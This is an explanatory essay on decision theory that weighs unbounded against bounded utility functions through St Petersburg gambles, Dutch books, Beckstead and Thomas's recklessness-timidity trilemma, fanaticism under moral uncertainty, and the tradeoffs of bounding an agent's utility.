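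Christiano assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible probability distribution, but several readers objected that real beliefs need not include such mixtures. For example, if an agent thinks that, for each n, an outcome with utility 2ⁿ has a probability of at most 1/4ⁿ, its expected utility is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, even though its utility has no limit. The expectation also stays finite if the agent mixes two sets of beliefs like this, or learns that something it thought possible has happened.

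Christiano agreed that one can reject his starting assumption, but replied that an agent who does so would have no preferences about St Petersburg gambles, even in a thought experiment. This goes further than thinking the gambles unlikely. He also thinks that, given his own beliefs, the expected number of happy people already diverges as the St Petersburg sum does. He had begun to doubt unbounded utilities when he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress or the harm from an AI takeover, and found that making utility proportional to population gave him no coherent answers.

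The objection shows that unbounded utility is consistent with some beliefs, but those beliefs have to be extremely firm. If a person thinks there is even one chance in a million that the probabilities fall as slowly as in a St Petersburg gamble, her expected utility is infinite. She can't avoid this by insisting that only finitely many outcomes are possible, because one of them would then be the best and her utility would be bounded.

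### Gambles the axioms do not cover

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it does not settle this dispute. In the earlier example with the holiday and the dinner, the agent valued a ticket by replacing the dinner with an equally good gamble on the holiday. If the ticket had a hundred prizes, she could replace them one at a time. With infinitely many prizes she would never finish, and the independence axiom doesn't guarantee that an endless series of equally good replacements leaves her with a ticket as good as the original.

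An agent can therefore satisfy all four axioms for finite gambles and still have unbounded utility. But if Lin extends her preferences to the St Petersburg ticket, she violates continuity, because she values any nonzero chance of getting the ticket more than $10. Pascal's wager leads to the same violation, but here every prize is finite.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a set of axioms from which both an agent's probabilities and its utilities can be derived. The first six justify the expected utility rule for gambles with finitely many possible prizes, and the seventh, P7, extends it to gambles with infinitely many. Roughly, under P7, a gamble that is at least as good as every possible prize of a second gamble is at least as good as the second gamble itself, and a gamble that is no better than each of those prizes is no better than the second gamble. Peter Fishburn later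 proved that Savage's axioms together imply that utility is bounded.

Suppose Lin can have an ordinary St Petersburg ticket or a deluxe one that pays $3 instead of $2 if the first flip is heads, and is otherwise identical. Each ticket is worth more to her than any prize on the other, so by P7 each is at least as good as the other, and they tie. But the deluxe ticket pays more half the time and never pays less, so by the earlier axioms it is strictly better, which contradicts the tie. Bounded utility avoids this contradiction because no ticket can be better than all of its own prizes.

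Someone committed to unbounded utility can reasonably respond that P7 is at fault. P7 no longer seems obvious once one considers a gamble that is better than any of its possible prizes, because it is then unclear why those prizes should limit the gamble's value. But without P7 or a substitute, nothing guarantees that the expected utility rule applies to infinite gambles, and a choice that affects the distant future may well be such a gamble.

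### McGee's bets

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee argued that people with unbounded utility are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes his bets, which depend on when a fair coin first lands tails. The amounts are in units of utility, and a bet is void if neither of its conditions comes true.

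| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The bets continue forever in the same pattern, and each has a positive expected gain, but anyone who accepts them all loses exactly 1 unit. She gains 3 and loses 4 if tails first comes on toss 1, and gains 9 and loses 10 if it first comes on toss 2. Bounded utility would prevent this loss, because the bookmaker would eventually have no prize large enough to continue the pattern.

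In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that accepting any finite number of the bets is a good idea, that accepting all of them is not, and that these judgments are consistent. The arithmetic supports him, since the first 100 bets together have an expected gain of almost 2. All of it comes from the tiny chance that tails first comes on toss 100, when the last bet pays an enormous sum and no later bet takes it away. Someone who accepts infinitely many bets has no last bet to provide this gain. Yudkowsky compares this to being offered any whole number of dollars one names. Every choice is worse than some other, but that is no reason to stop valuing money beyond a certain amount.

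Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar point with a story about Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. If she takes infinitely many of them, she will be expelled from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece, yet taking them all is a disaster. Eve should choose a whole set of pieces rather than decide on each one separately, and McGee's gambler should do the same with the bets. Eve's case doesn't require unbounded utility, so the problem seems to come from infinite packages of decisions.

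Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on *Trust in Bayes*, objected that this gives up too much. We calculate the expected value of each choice so that our choices add up to a good result, and McGee had shown that bounded utilities ensure this. Yudkowsky answered that a bound would be a hack that gave him the wrong values and would not remove the problem. An agent whose utility never reaches 1 could keep trading 0.5 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and never collect anything. That example, like Eve's, seriously weakens McGee's case for a bound.

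It doesn't answer Russell and Isaacs, whose argument leads Lin to a sure loss without an infinite series of offers. Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for B, a ticket for a separate game with the same odds, and to add $100. The ride there costs $50, so the swap would still leave her ahead, and she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than $116 or any other finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she was certain to be better off staying at home.

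Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible discovery on a list, and better given at least one of them, it should be better overall, even if the list is infinite. Lin prefers B plus $100 to A before she hears any results, but once she learns B's result, whatever it is, she prefers A. She would also have reason to pay not to hear the result, and to ignore a friend with the same values who knew it and told her not to swap.

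Decision theorists often defend the finite version of this principle, which is close to the independence axiom, by arguing that people who violate it show the same faults: they choose a plan that is sure to be worse and pay to avoid information. Arntzenius and colleagues could say that Lin is rational but unable to bind herself to a plan. But as Russell and Isaacs reply, that defence would also excuse people who violate the finite principle, so anyone who uses it for Lin has less reason to accept expected utility theory.

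Even so, the case against unbounded utility is not conclusive. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who prefers any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the chance is of enough extra years. His preferences seem perfectly coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs agree that these preferences seem fine, and admit that "we're not sure what to think". Their own principle doesn't strictly require a bound. It allows some goods to be infinitely better than others, as long as there is no endless list of prospects each at least twice as good as the last.

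### What this does to the case for total utilitarianism

Michael St. Jules, a writer on effective altruism, uses these results against total utilitarianism. Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from the axioms of expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto. If total welfare has no limit, a total utilitarian who maximises its expected value is in Lin's position, with happy lives in place of dollars. The arguments that best support Harsanyi's axioms therefore count against total utilitarianism, the view that people hoped to derive from them.

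St. Jules cites a theorem by the philosopher Zachary Goodsell against defences of utilitarianism that don't use the independence axiom. The theorem shows that, given one modest assumption about adding people, three principles conflict when there is no limit on how many people there could be. Stochastic dominance means that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Impartiality means that it doesn't matter who has which life. Anteriority, a relative of ex ante Pareto, means that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they do exist.

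Suppose the number of people who will ever live depends on when a coin first lands heads, and all of them would be equally happy. Group 1 has 2 possible members, group 2 has 4, group 3 has 8, and so on. Under the original plan, group 1 exists if the first heads comes on flip 1, group 2 if it comes on flip 2, and so on, so a member of group 1 has a ½ chance of existing, a member of group 2 has ¼, and a member of group 3 has ⅛.

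A revised plan brings in people from later groups. If flip 1 lands heads, everyone in group 1 and a randomly chosen half of group 2 exist. That makes 4 people instead of 2, and each member of group 2 still has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of existing. If heads first comes on flip 2, half of group 3 and a quarter of group 4 exist. That makes 8 people instead of 4, and each person's chance is still ⅛ in group 3 and 1/16 in group 4. There are always more groups, so the plan can continue this way forever.

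Anteriority implies that the two plans are equally good, because every possible person has the same chance of the same happy life under both. But the revised plan produces twice as many happy people whenever the coin lands heads, so it must be better if more happy people are better. A total utilitarian cannot resolve this conflict by comparing the expected number of people, because that number is infinite under both plans.

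St. Jules also cites a theorem by Russell that stochastic dominance and impartiality conflict with separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on people or events it cannot affect. Utilitarians have often used separability to argue against rival views. They object, for instance, that if only average welfare matters, whether it is good to have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

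St. Jules concludes that utilitarianism is either irrational or undermined by natural extensions of the principles that support it, and does not claim that this makes any other theory true. A utilitarian could accept the principles only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, where they are consistent. But she would need to explain why the reasons for them don't also apply to gambles with infinitely many. Anteriority rests on the idea that a change cannot matter if it makes no difference to anyone's prospects, and this seems just as plausible when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

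Bounding the utility function would not remove this conflict. Someone who maximised the expectation of W/(W + 1), where W is total welfare, would also prefer the revised plan, because it has more happy people however the coin lands. She would avoid Lin's mistakes but would still have to give up anteriority.

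## The choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitive preferences

Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility could respond to these contradictions by setting aside gambles with infinitely many outcomes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a problem that would remain, because each gamble in it has only two outcomes. The problem also doesn't depend on the expected utility rule, so it affects rival theories of choice too.

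A dying person has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

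Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so refusing any one of them seems overcautious. Yet accepting them all means trading a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. In Francis's *Summary* of the paper, the tickets save other people's lives instead, ten times as many with each swap. Refusing is then even harder to defend, because someone might be content with 1,000 years of life for themselves, but that doesn't justify letting other people die.

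### Three properties and a proof

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. Under a reckless theory about years of life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life is better than 100 years for certain.

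On a timid theory, sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, outweighs a tiny fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas define "tiny" using a standard of closeness, which specifies when two probabilities count as close. A theory is timid if, under every such standard, there are a payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a smaller q, such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff. A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

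If a theory is not timid, then under some standard for which cuts in probability count as slight, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight cut. Suppose a 0.1% cut counts as slight. Starting with any payoff for certain, we can repeatedly cut the probability by 0.1% of its current value and raise the payoff enough to make each gamble better than the last. After 13,809 steps, the probability is below one in a million. If the theory is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original certainty. The same method works for any starting payoff and any target probability above zero, so a transitive theory that is not timid is reckless.

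A stricter standard for which probabilities count as close only makes the sequence longer. The cuts in probability can pass any threshold, because every standard must count the probabilities just above and just below it as close to it. One cut can therefore reach the threshold and the next can go below it. A parallel proof applies to suffering, where a reckless theory prefers many years of misery for certain to a tiny chance of sufficiently many more.

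### Recklessness and unbounded value

A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when value is unbounded. Value is unbounded if, for any good payoff x and any number n, some finite payoff is worth more than n times as much as x, where getting nothing has a value of 0.

If value is unbounded, then for any payoff x and any probability p, however small, there is a payoff y worth more than 1/p times as much as x. A chance p of y then has a higher expected value than getting x for certain, so the theory ranks the gamble higher and is therefore reckless.

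If value is bounded, then for some payoff x and some number n, no payoff is worth more than n times as much as x. A 1/n chance of any payoff then has an expected value no higher than x's, so it is no better than getting x for certain, and the theory is not reckless. For example, if no life could be worth more than 1,000 times as much as one extra year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best possible life would be no better than getting that year for certain.

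Unbounded expected utility and total utilitarianism behave alike in extreme cases in that both can be reckless. Someone who maximises expected total welfare is reckless about creating happy lives, because total welfare has no upper limit, and a paperclip maximiser is reckless about paperclips for the same reason. Each would give up any certain amount of what it values for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough amount. A total utilitarian whose utility is W/(W + 1), where W is total welfare, is not reckless, because that utility stays below 1 however large W gets.

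Ordinary caution doesn't prevent recklessness. Suppose someone's utility is the number of zeros in the number of years they live, and immediate death has a utility of 0. After n swaps, the devil's ticket has an expected utility of 0.999ⁿ × n, which stops rising after 999 swaps, so they would stop there with about a 37% chance of living 10^999 years. But they would keep swapping if the prizes were large enough, as in Menger's version of the St Petersburg gamble.

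The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion has the same weakness. It lets a cautious person give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities, for example by squaring them. A one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of one in a trillion. But if utility is unbounded, a large enough payoff at those odds still outweighs any guaranteed payoff.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky had described a similar series of offers in 2009, in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. It begins with someone who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, a salesman for Omega, an imaginary being whose offers are always reliable, will replace the lifespan with 10 to the power of the old one and lower the chance of survival from 80% to 79.99992%. Further offers of the same kind are free. After about 2.3 billion of them, the chance of survival is 1 in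 10^1,000, and the salesman charges another penny to restore the original 80%.

Logarithmic utility provides no protection here, because the logarithm of each new lifespan equals the previous lifespan. Someone who accepts every offer and then pays to return has spent two cents to end up where they began. They prefer each gamble to the one before it, but prefer the first to the last. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove this kind of vulnerability.

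Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who pointed out that someone with unbounded utility for lifespan would trade the 80% chance for a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of a long enough life. Yudkowsky added a series of attractive offers leading to that trade. He admitted that this dilemma, unlike the dust-speck question, confused him. One commenter advised refusing at an arbitrary step, since human motivations don't form a consistent whole. Another would probably have accepted every offer. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, the second commenter is reckless, and the first is timid if no lifespan, however long, would make the refused step worth taking.

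### The case for accepting recklessness

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that recklessness is less bad than the alternatives. The argument assumes that an outcome with more total value is better, but it doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. According to Wilkinson, anyone who rejects recklessness has to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

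Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), gives a simple argument of this last kind. Suppose a machine draws one of 100 numbered balls. A safe option creates one happy life whatever the result, and a risky option creates 99 happy lives if the machine draws ball 1 or 2. The same draw determines how many happy lives there will be on a distant planet that nobody here can influence.

| Happy lives | Ball 1 or 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 | … | Ball 100 |
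|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| Risky option | 99 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 98 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 99 |
| Risky option plus planet | 99 | 1 | 2 | … | 98 |

With the planet included, the safe option gives a 2% chance of one life and a 1% chance of each number from 2 to 99. The risky option gives a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98 and a 2% chance of 99. The risky option only replaces a 1% chance of one life with a 1% chance of 99 lives, so it is better by stochastic dominance. By separability, the planet should not affect the choice, so the risky option is also better without it. With a million balls, by the same reasoning, a two-in-a-million chance of 999,999 lives is better than one life for certain. Someone who accepts both stochastic dominance and separability must therefore be reckless.

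The argument Wilkinson considers most compelling concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. It adds two principles to stochastic dominance. The first, background independence, is that known facts about distant lives should not change how someone ranks options that don't affect those lives. The second, negative reflection, is that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it is not better before the answer is known.

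Suppose someone who rejects recklessness prefers a safe option to a long shot. If they are uncertain enough about how much value there was in the Indus Valley, the long shot can stochastically dominate the safe option once they include that value in the total. This can happen even though the valley's history is statistically independent of their choice. They should then prefer the long shot. But if they learned exactly what had happened in the valley after years of research, background independence would require them to prefer the safe option again, whatever they learned. They know this in advance, yet they must choose the long shot now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness.

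### Russell's examination of these arguments

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principles behind both arguments create problems for recklessness when they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. He first proves that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the conflict St. Jules cited against utilitarianism.

Suppose a St Petersburg gamble creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip n. Two other gambles, one here and one in a distant galaxy, use the same flips plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, the gamble here creates one life, and the distant one creates one fewer than twice as many lives as the St Petersburg gamble. If it lands tails, the two gambles swap results. Each therefore has a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. These are the odds of the St Petersburg gamble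 with one life fewer in every outcome, so by stochastic dominance each is worse than the St Petersburg gamble.

By separability, the two worse gambles together must be worse than two copies of the St Petersburg gamble. But both pairs create the same total number of lives however the coins land. For example, if the first heads comes on flip 3, the worse gambles create 1 and 15 lives, while the two copies create 8 each. The pairs must therefore be equally good, so separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

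A defender of recklessness could restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The argument with the balls would still work, and the contradiction would disappear. Russell asks what could justify the restriction. If a distant galaxy is irrelevant because we cannot affect it, the number of possible outcomes there should make no difference.

Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the argument's premises can still be defended, for example by applying separability only when distant events are statistically independent of one's own gamble. Russell's proof doesn't meet this condition, because the outcomes in both places depend on the same coins, and neither does the argument with the balls. Wilkinson's own argument uses independent uncertainty, so the restriction doesn't affect it. Kosonen suggests that the restriction may be justified because it preserves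 stochastic dominance and some form of separability. This gives us more reason to hope that the restricted principle is true than to believe it.

Russell's objection to the Indus Valley argument is more serious. Lin violated negative reflection because she preferred ticket B plus $100 to her own St Petersburg ticket, but no longer did once she knew what B had paid. Every reckless theory allows pairs of gambles like these. Stochastic dominance and negative reflection together therefore rule out recklessness, so Wilkinson cannot use both to support recklessness.

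Russell then tries a weaker principle that covers only finite lists of discoveries. With background independence, stochastic dominance and a few other assumptions, it implies recklessness about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. For example, suppose the utility of n happy lives is −1/2ⁿ, which rises from −1 towards 0. Learning of ten extra happy lives in ancient Egypt divides every utility by 1,024, so no choice changes. This utility is bounded as long as all lives are happy. But if each miserable life lowers n by one, ten miserable lives and no happy ones have a utility of −1,024, and twenty have about −1 million. The agent is therefore reckless about miserable lives but not about happy ones.

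Russell does not know whether recklessness is correct, and considers every consistent view strange. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that intuitions against recklessness cannot be satisfied in full generality because they conflict with three modest principles: that betterness never runs in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But Tarsney finds that a positive argument for even a weak form of recklessness needs more contentious premises. In a 2025 survey, Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive.

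### Infinite payoffs again

A reckless person also has to accept Pascal's wager, preferring a tiny chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite one. Because they are reckless, they prefer the same tiny chance of some vast finite payoff to the certain one. An infinite payoff is better still, so they must also prefer the tiny chance of it. Leaving infinite values out of the theory does not avoid this conclusion, because the argument only requires the person to accept that an infinite payoff is possible and better than a finite one.

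Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue for as long as they have any doubt that infinite value is impossible. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that recklessness already commits people to pursuing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, because it would be suspiciously convenient if all such differences cancelled out.

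Recklessness may have less practical effect today than this suggests, because helping civilisation to survive and flourish is valuable if the future is finite and probably also improves the chance of infinite value. But recklessness would still change people's reasons. Beckstead and Thomas note that a reckless person's main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give them infinite value.

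### Slight confidence in a reckless theory

Someone who thinks recklessness is probably wrong may still have to act recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas show this by applying Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people. Suppose a person's preferences and the theories they take seriously meet Harsanyi's assumptions, including that the person prefers one option to another whenever some theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. The person's utility is then a positively weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utility for some good has no upper limit, and no other theory counts that good as bad, the sum has no upper limit either.

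For example, suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.999 to a theory on which no outcome is worth more than 1, and 0.001 to total utilitarianism, scaled so that saving a million lives is worth 1. She can save a million lives for certain, which is worth 1 on both theories, so this option has a utility of 0.999 + 0.001 = 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving N lives has a utility of at least N/10¹⁸ from total utilitarianism alone, so she should take the gamble if N is more than 10¹⁸. If she gave total utilitarianism a smaller weight, N would have to be larger, but for any weight above zero, some N would be large enough.

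A non-utilitarian theory can also dominate the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, and the right room contains one person whom the robot can see. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, which assigns −1 to entering the left room and −2 to entering the right. It gives 1% to a duty-based theory, which assigns −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right. The weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the left room scores higher under the utilitarian theory.

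This example depends on the sizes of the numbers, and it is hard to say what would make one theory's −10,000 comparable with another's −2. Beckstead and Thomas's argument avoids this difficulty because any positive weight leads to recklessness. Szabo and colleagues propose ranking actions by the weighted median of the theories' evaluations instead of the average, which would make the robot go left. But if there are only two theories, the median always matches the one with more credence, so a theory with 49% credence would have no influence even when the stakes were catastrophic according to it and trivial according to the other.

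Other philosophers recommend acting on the moral theory one finds most likely, or deny that there are rules for moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result might be a reason to adopt such a view, since otherwise a theory one almost entirely rejects would decide extreme cases.

### Whether to do without a formal theory

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests a fourth option, which is to stop expecting a formal theory to cover these cases. People made rational choices long before decision theory existed, and physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them. Many supporters of decision theory already accept that it fails for the St Petersburg gamble. Schwitzgebel thinks we can also disregard the theory when probabilities are small enough, without setting an exact threshold.

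In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that any set of dispositions covering all the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, whether or not anyone writes it down as a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. He argued that anyone who really received such an offer would have to rethink so much about the world that they cannot know now what would be reasonable then, and that there may be no single right answer.

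Chappell is right that the proof applies to informal rankings too. It even applies to someone who thinks two tickets cannot be compared. If no payoff, however large, would make the next swap better, then the current ticket is "no worse" in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and the view is timid. Schwitzgebel avoids this result only by declining to say how he ranks the tickets. A person who never expects to meet the devil can reasonably do that, but someone writing a decision rule for a machine has to specify in advance what it will do.

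## Bounded utility and what it costs

The simplest rule that covers every offer without making a machine reckless is to maximise expected utility with a bounded utility function.

### A function with an upper limit

Suppose an agent's utility for saving n lives is

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/K)

Here e is about 2.718, and K, which controls how soon utility levels off, is 10 billion.

| Lives saved | Utility |
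|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 8 billion | 0.55 |
| 100 billion | 0.99995 |
| 1 trillion | less than 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Saving more people always increases utility, but utility never reaches 1. For small numbers of people, utility is almost proportional to the number saved. Saving a million people has 999,950 times the utility of saving one, so someone choosing between two malaria charities would hardly ever notice the limit.

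Suppose the stranger from Pascal's mugging offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and the agent thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that he will. His offer has an expected utility of at most 10⁻²⁰, however many lives he promises. As before, the money could otherwise do as much good as saving a thousandth of a life, which has a utility of about 0.001 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁻¹³. That is at least ten million times the expected utility of the offer, so the agent keeps its five dollars.

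If the agent thought the chance was 10⁻¹², it would pay, because the offer would be worth about ten times as much as the money. So an agent with bounded utility still takes long shots, but only above a minimum probability, here about 10⁻¹³. Paying at 10⁻¹² is less strange than it sounds, because even if the stranger could save only the eight billion people on Earth, paying would save 0.008 lives on average, eight times what the money would otherwise achieve.

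The agent also copes well with the devil's offers when each swap multiplies the lives saved by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. Starting with a ticket that saves one life, it accepts eleven swaps, which give it a 98.9% chance of saving 100 billion people. It refuses the twelfth swap however many lives the next ticket would save.

### A second limit for threats

In Yudkowsky's original story, the stranger threatens to kill people, and an agent with this function responds badly to threats. If n is negative when lives are lost, killing a trillion people has a utility of 1 − e¹⁰⁰, or about −2.7 × 10⁴³. The agent would pay five dollars to reduce the probability of these deaths by anything more than about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷. An agent with linear utility would pay only if the reduction was more than 10⁻¹⁵. The function levels off for gains but falls faster and faster for losses, so the upper limit has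 made the agent much easier to threaten. Russell's function −1/2ⁿ, which made an agent reckless only about miserable lives, has the same shape.

The obvious repair is to limit disutility as well. The utility of losing n lives could be −(1 − e^(−n/K)), which mirrors the curve for gains and never falls below −1. A threat with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ then has an expected disutility of at most 10⁻²⁰, so the agent refuses to pay.

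Beckstead and Thomas are even more sceptical of lower limits on utility than of upper ones, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. Suppose a coin flip will save one person on heads and kill a trillion on tails. The agent with two limits would change the flip so that it saves two people on heads and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 on tails, because saving the second person raises the agent's utility by 10⁻¹⁰, while the extra deaths together lower it by less than 10⁻⁴³.

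The agent also takes extreme risks when every option is terrible. The certain death of 100 billion people has a utility of −0.99995. A gamble with a 99.99% chance that 3↑↑↑↑3 people die and a 0.01% chance that nobody does has an expected utility of −0.9999, which is higher, so the agent prefers the gamble.

### People the agent cannot affect

So far, n has counted only the lives that the agent saves or loses. If it cares about happy lives wherever they are, n should also include people in distant places. For the function with only an upper limit, this makes no difference to most choices. If there are b more happy people in a distant galaxy,

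u(n + b) = 1 − e^(−b/K) × e^(−n/K)

Adding the extra people multiplies every difference in expected utility between the agent's options by the same factor, e^(−b/K), so the ranking stays the same, as it did with Russell's function. It also stays the same if the agent is unsure how many distant people there are, provided their number is statistically independent of the outcomes of its own gambles.

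Very few utility functions ensure that learning of one additional distant life never changes any choice. With such a function, the utilities before and after the discovery must represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in scale and zero point. Each additional life therefore adds a fixed multiple, r, of what the previous life added.

If r is 1, utility is linear and has no upper or lower limit. If r is less than 1, utility levels off as lives are added, but it has no lower limit because the loss from each life removed is larger than the previous loss by the same factor. If r is more than 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper one. Only linear and exponential functions keep independent background facts from affecting choices, and none of them is bounded on both sides.

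The agent with two limits must therefore sometimes change its decision because of people it cannot affect. Let n = 0 be the number of happy people it initially believes exist. It is offered a gamble with an even chance of creating 20 billion happy people or killing 10 billion. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 0.865 − ½ × 0.632, or about 0.12, so the agent takes it. But suppose astronomers first discover 50 billion happy people in a distant galaxy. The gamble now leads to n = 70 billion or n = 40 billion, with an average utility of 0.990. The agent refuses it because doing nothing leaves n at 50 billion, with a utility of 0.993.

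Beckstead and Thomas describe a worse case, which also affects the function with only an upper limit. In this case, the distant facts are linked to the agent's own chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some physical theory is true, and if it is, 300 billion happy people live in a distant galaxy. One option creates a trillion times that many people here if the theory is true. The other creates 300 billion people here, but only if the theory is false and the agent wins a lottery, which together have a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹³.

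The first option creates a trillion times as many people with more than a trillion times the probability. But if the theory is true, the distant galaxy has already brought utility within 10⁻¹³ of its limit, so the first option adds less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on average. The second adds almost 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the agent chooses it. An agent with linear utility would choose the first option regardless of what it knew about the galaxy.

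Alex Mennen, who has argued for bounded utility on LessWrong, questions whether distant facts should always be irrelevant. Mennen's follow-up post, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, describes a case in which Alice and Bob are in danger and only one can be saved. If an exact copy of Alice has just left for another planet, Mennen thinks this is a reason to save Bob, because Bob would otherwise lose his only life. The example is persuasive, but it depends on a special connection between Alice and her copy, so it doesn't show that the happiness of 50 billion strangers somewhere else is a reason to refuse a gamble.

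The post also considers a way to bound utility on both sides without this problem. Each part of the universe gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Utility is the weighted sum of how well things go in each part, so it is bounded if no single part can be good or bad without limit. Distant people add a fixed amount that cancels out of every comparison, and a mugger can never control more than the total weight of 1. But two identical lives may then count for different amounts because of where they take place. Mennen finds this hard to justify unless there is, in some physical sense, more of an experience in one place than in another.

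### Timidity near the limit

Refusing the devil's twelfth swap seems sensible, but it commits the agent to strange refusals in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000, but 1% of the time it fails and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. If activated, each version almost certainly saves ten times as many people as the last, and at worst saves one person fewer.

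The agent accepts the first nine improvements but refuses the tenth, which would increase the number saved from one trillion to ten trillion. It values a 9.9% chance of saving nine trillion more people less than a 0.1% chance of saving one trillion. This is harder to defend than refusing the devil, because the larger payoff is 99 times as likely as the loss.

Another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples uses ordinary probabilities. A coin flip gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years is already very close to the best possible life, the person would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if that meant one more second of misery on tails.

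The limit also creates a conflict between total utilitarians and the people they want to help. A total utilitarian can adopt it without changing how she ranks outcomes. But suppose a trillion people are in danger, and she can either save 10 billion of them, chosen at random, or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. The first option has a utility of 0.63 and the second 0.5, so she chooses the first, which gives each person a 1% chance of survival instead of 50%. This choice violates ex ante Pareto, one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Someone who became a utilitarian because of Harsanyi's argument therefore has a strong reason to reject the limit.

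### Where to put the limit

The value of 10 billion for K was only illustrative. In the LessWrong discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant pointed out that people who design an agent from scratch can give it bounded utility. Another replied that any bounds would be arbitrary and that Pascal's mugging would still work if they were wide enough.

With K at 10¹⁰⁰, the agent would pay five dollars for any chance above 10⁻¹⁰³ of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. But a small K makes the agent give little weight to additional lives once many are saved. With K at 1,000, it would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 63% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

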